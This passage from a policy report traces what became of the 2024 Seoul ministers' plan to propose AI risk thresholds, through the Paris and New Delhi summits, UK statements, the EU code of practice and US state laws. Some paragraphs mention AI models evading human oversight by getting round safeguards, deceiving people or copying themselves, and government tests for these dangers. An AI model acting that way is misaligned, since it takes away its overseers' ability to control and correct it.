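In paragraph W3 of the Ministerial Statement, the ministers said they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without appropriate safeguards. They also planned to define the abilities that could pose such risks. They hoped to have proposals "for consideration" before the Paris summit, but governments would have been free to reject them. The ministers didn't assign any ministry or organisation to write the proposals.

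In paragraph 1.2, the ministers recognised that governments have a role in establishing frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models in their own countries. They also saw an "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of models that could pose severe risks, which is weaker than requiring such evaluations.

The ministers were more specific than the companies about the dangers. In paragraph 1.3 they named models that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. They did not explain how much help is meaningful. Non-state actors are groups such as terrorists, so the example excludes help for a government's own weapons programme. One of Anthropic's thresholds later covered such help. For governments, the ministers relied on existing treaties, including the Chemical Weapons Convention.

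Paragraph 1.4 concerns models that might evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying themselves and adapting without explicit permission. Here the ministers counted a model's "capability or propensity", meaning what it can do as well as what it tends to do. Including propensity was useful, as OpenAI's concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra later showed.

The ministers didn't mention cyberattacks, although OpenAI and Google had already included them in their policies, and cyberattacks were the first area in which a model reached OpenAI's Critical level. The two dangers they named were only examples, so the ministers could have added others in their proposals.

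| | Companies' pledge, 21 May 2024 | Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What the threshold marks | A severe risk that would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced | A risk that would be "severe" without appropriate safeguards |
| Who sets it | Each company, with advice from others | Governments, companies, civil society and academics together, with nobody in charge |
| Dangers named | None | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evasion of human oversight |
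| What happens at the threshold | The company follows a process it has written, and in the extreme case does not develop or deploy the model | Nothing specified |
| Due before the Paris summit | A published framework from each company | Proposals, as an "ambition" |

Calling a risk "severe" describes how bad it is, but calling it "intolerable" means judging that nobody should accept it. In the earlier invented example, where releasing a model without safeguards would add 500 expected deaths a year, every minister at Seoul could have called the risk severe without deciding whether the company should be allowed to release the model. The ministers therefore avoided the hardest question about thresholds, which is when a risk is too great to accept, and their statement does not require companies or governments to stop anything.

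Unlike the pledge, their plan could still have produced a threshold that many governments accepted and that applied to every developer in their countries, including those that had promised nothing. That threshold would also have given critics a fixed standard for judging the companies' own limits.

### How others described the agreement

The UK government announced in a press release that countries had agreed "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", but the ministers had not used the word "shared" about thresholds. Shared thresholds would require the countries to agree on the same limits, whereas several competing proposals would have fulfilled the plan in paragraph W3. Later in the press release, the government accurately described the "ambition of developing proposals". Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary, also distinguished between the two Seoul texts, saying that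 companies were establishing thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

A minister then told the UK Parliament that countries had "agreed to set thresholds", according to *AI Seoul Summit*, a page on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. The ministers' agreement had expressed only an ambition to draft proposals. Computer Weekly went further than the minister, reporting in its headline that 27 nations and the EU would "set red lines on AI risk", although the article noted that the ministers' statement lacked specificity.

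"Red line" often means something stricter than the thresholds the ministers discussed. An expert survey by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, later defined it as an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. The ministers' thresholds concern risks that would be severe without safeguards, so a developer could cross one and continue after adding adequate safeguards.

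### The work before Paris

The OECD did much of the visible work on thresholds between the two summits. In *Seeking your views*, a public consultation that closed in September 2024, it asked how governments or companies could set thresholds and what requirements should apply to systems that exceed them.

The OECD also ran the expert survey with the Centre for the Governance of AI and the University of Oxford. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 166 of the 379 experts invited took part in September and October 2024, responding to 98 statements. They generally supported measures that the Seoul pledge does not require. They generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and most thought that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model had passed a threshold, that governments should be able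 to enforce it, and that a company should disclose any breach publicly.

The experts disagreed about much of what the ministers needed to know, including how to justify a particular threshold, how many levels there should be, and what a company should do after a breach besides reporting it. Some doubted that thresholds were a suitable tool at all. The survey may have understated this doubt, because it had no direct question about whether thresholds were appropriate, and its wording may have implied that they were.

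The full survey came out in August 2025, six months after the Paris summit, but officials saw preliminary results earlier. The researchers presented them to an expert group on 14 November 2024, according to minutes published by the OECD (2025). Participants compared thresholds with speed limits, which make sense if danger rises substantially above a certain speed, and questioned whether AI risks always follow that pattern. Some also warned of a significant gap between what researchers can measure and what they want to measure.

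Before the summit, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, argued in *AI risk thresholds* that, despite these uncertainties, governments should adopt interim thresholds, "even if imperfect", and commit to revising them. METR had made much the same case for company policies in 2023.

### Paris, February 2025

On 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened, the OECD and the UK's AI Safety Institute held a two-hour official side event on thresholds. The agenda, in the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), cites the ambition ministers had agreed at Seoul. Their proposals were supposed to be ready by then, but the title of the first panel, "Why (or why not) thresholds?", still left open whether to use thresholds at all.

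Speakers included staff from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. According to the organisers' summary, participants disagreed, much as Campos and his critics had, about whether AI could have numerical limits like those in aviation and nuclear power. They noted that developers often set thresholds for the same few dangers, including weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, but warned against groupthink.

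The organisers ended with a list of open questions, including what actions should follow when a model crosses a threshold, and gave an email address at the UK technology department for anyone working on the answers. Nine months after Seoul, they wrote that the discussions had "started this urgent process" of involving governments, companies and the public in setting thresholds.

The summit's main statement, in the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), does not mention thresholds, severe risks or any dangerous ability. The signatories commended the earlier summits and wrote that they "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They wrote much more about access to AI, energy use, jobs and sustainable development. On risk, they promised to keep working on "information integrity", which concerns problems such as false or misleading content.

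Of the 27 countries in the Ministerial Statement, 21 signed in Paris. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United States and the UK did not, even though the UK had co-hosted the Seoul summit and promised to "play the leading role" on thresholds. China, which had stayed out of the ministers' agreement, signed.

A separate working group of members from 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups had spent seven months preparing for Paris. Its Indian and French co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, described the results in their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. The group mapped the issues that AI governance should cover, from safety to linguistic diversity, and collected descriptions of existing initiatives. The co-chairs decided not to publish the collection because they had "neither the capacity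 nor the legitimacy" to verify it.

The co-chairs called the group's exchanges on making different countries' standards and policies work together "inconclusive". Shared thresholds would have needed that kind of agreement. But the co-chairs mentioned no attempt to negotiate thresholds, so the group's difficulties don't show that governments tried and failed to agree on them.

### New Delhi, February 2026

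A year later, the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026) still contained no proposal. The embassy lists 87 countries and two international organisations as endorsers, including the UK, the United States, China and Russia. The list includes all 27 countries from the Ministerial Statement except Nigeria and Türkiye. None of the declaration's seven themes concerns severe risks. In the passage on security, the countries recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and described a voluntary platform for sharing tools, tests and best practices.

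Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the declaration contained no concrete commitments. Companies made two new voluntary promises at the summit, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, but these did not address thresholds either. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* describes them as commitments on understanding how people use AI in practice and on testing models in more languages.

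By then, civil society groups had begun the job ministers had set themselves. According to Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), these groups were bringing scientists and other experts together to seek agreement on red lines for risks such as bioterrorism. If they succeed, governments will have a text to consider, but it will have no official standing.

### Why no proposal appeared

Neither summit declaration explains what happened to the ministers' plan. The difficulties the OECD's experts described are the most obvious explanation. Governments could hardly have agreed on how many expected deaths were acceptable when specialists did not trust the methods for estimating them.

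But this explains only why there were no numerical thresholds. The ministers had also planned to define dangerous abilities, and they could have started from definitions that several companies had already published. For instance, a proposal could have described what counts as meaningful help with a biological weapon and left the acceptable level of risk for later.

Changing political priorities probably mattered at least as much. The UK government had built the first summit around safety, but the hosts in Paris and New Delhi had broader aims. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) observes that the agenda had moved from AI safety towards spreading and adopting the technology. It adds that the United States opposed formal structures for governing AI globally, though its endorsement in New Delhi suggested that it might support voluntary cooperation. The plan for 27 countries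 to develop thresholds needed one government to keep pressing the others, and nothing in either declaration suggests that any did.

The UK's position had also become less clear. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the government had defined a level of dangerous capability that would trigger action, including for chemical and biological weapons. Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, replied that his department "does not set thresholds for dangerous capabilities in risk domains owned by other departments". He said that thresholds for these weapons were the responsibility of a combination of the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He did not say whether any of them had set one. Some secrecy may be sensible, since attackers could learn from a published threshold what worries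 the government, but it also prevents developers from planning around the limit.

Three weeks later, another minister told the House of Lords that the UK's AI Security Institute tested models "against clear red lines, including autonomous self-replication and deception". Westminster Brief's *AI Superintelligence* (2026) records that the institute had run more than 30 such tests in the previous couple of months. The minister's examples closely match the dangers in paragraph 1.4 of the Ministerial Statement, so some of the Statement's ideas may have survived in the institute's work. The minister did not explain what result would cross a red line or what the government would do if one did.

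In the same debate, a peer asked whether the UK might copy California's requirement that developers publish an assessment of catastrophic risks before releasing a model. The minister answered with plans for investment and training. Earlier he had said the government would legislate carefully and "where necessary".

### The European Union's code

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large risks that could spread across society. In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice that describes one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the law.

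Under Measure 4.1, which METR quotes in its comparison of company policies, a signatory defines "appropriate systemic risk tiers" for each risk it has identified. The tiers must meet three conditions:

- The company must define them in terms of what a model can do, though it may also use the model's tendencies, estimates of risk or other suitable measures.
- They must be measurable.
- At least one tier must be higher than anything the model has reached.

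The Seoul pledge left open whether a company could rely only on an estimate of expected harm. Under the first condition it cannot, which is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommended. The second condition is firmer than the pledge's statement that it "should be possible" to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

The third condition resembles Anthropic's promise, which it later dropped, to define each safety level in advance. A signatory of the code must always have a higher tier written down. Otherwise, a company whose model had passed its last threshold would have no warning point left, just as the model was becoming most dangerous. A company could still write a very vague or distant tier, although the word "measurable" limits how vague it can be.

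Measure 4.1 leaves the choice of tiers to companies. Two companies could set very different limits on help with biological weapons and both comply, provided their tiers were appropriate. Much therefore depends on what counts as appropriate, and companies no longer decide that alone, because the EU's AI Office supervises compliance.

Under Measure 4.2, the next part of the code, a signatory may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must act before proceeding, which can include restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market. The Seoul pledge did not mention withdrawal. As at Seoul, the company first assesses whether the risk is acceptable, but under the code officials can challenge that assessment.

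The European Commission gained the power to enforce these parts of the AI Act on 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the clause that METR quotes, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and these thresholds may have several tiers.

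The requirement to "comply with" the framework makes the biggest difference. After Seoul, a company that ignored its own framework risked criticism. In California it may be breaking the law, and the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a company training frontier models, so the threat of a public lawsuit may matter more than the fine.

Lawmakers also set a numerical threshold for "catastrophic" risks, which the ministers at Seoul never did for "severe" ones. The law covers risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing cyberattacks or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The first and last of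 these resemble the ministers' two examples.

These figures define the harm but not the threshold, so a company still decides which abilities would create a catastrophic risk and how to test for them. The law doesn't generally require it to stop at a threshold either. A company must do what its framework promises while the framework is in force, whether that is to hold back a model without adequate safeguards or only to review the risks.

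This gives companies another reason to prefer vague promises, since the state could sue a developer for exceeding exact limits. The law partly counters this by requiring a company to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. Outsiders can then see a company weakening its promises, as they did with xAI, but the law still allows the change.

New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois' SB 315 adds an audit requirement, which the Seoul pledge lacks.
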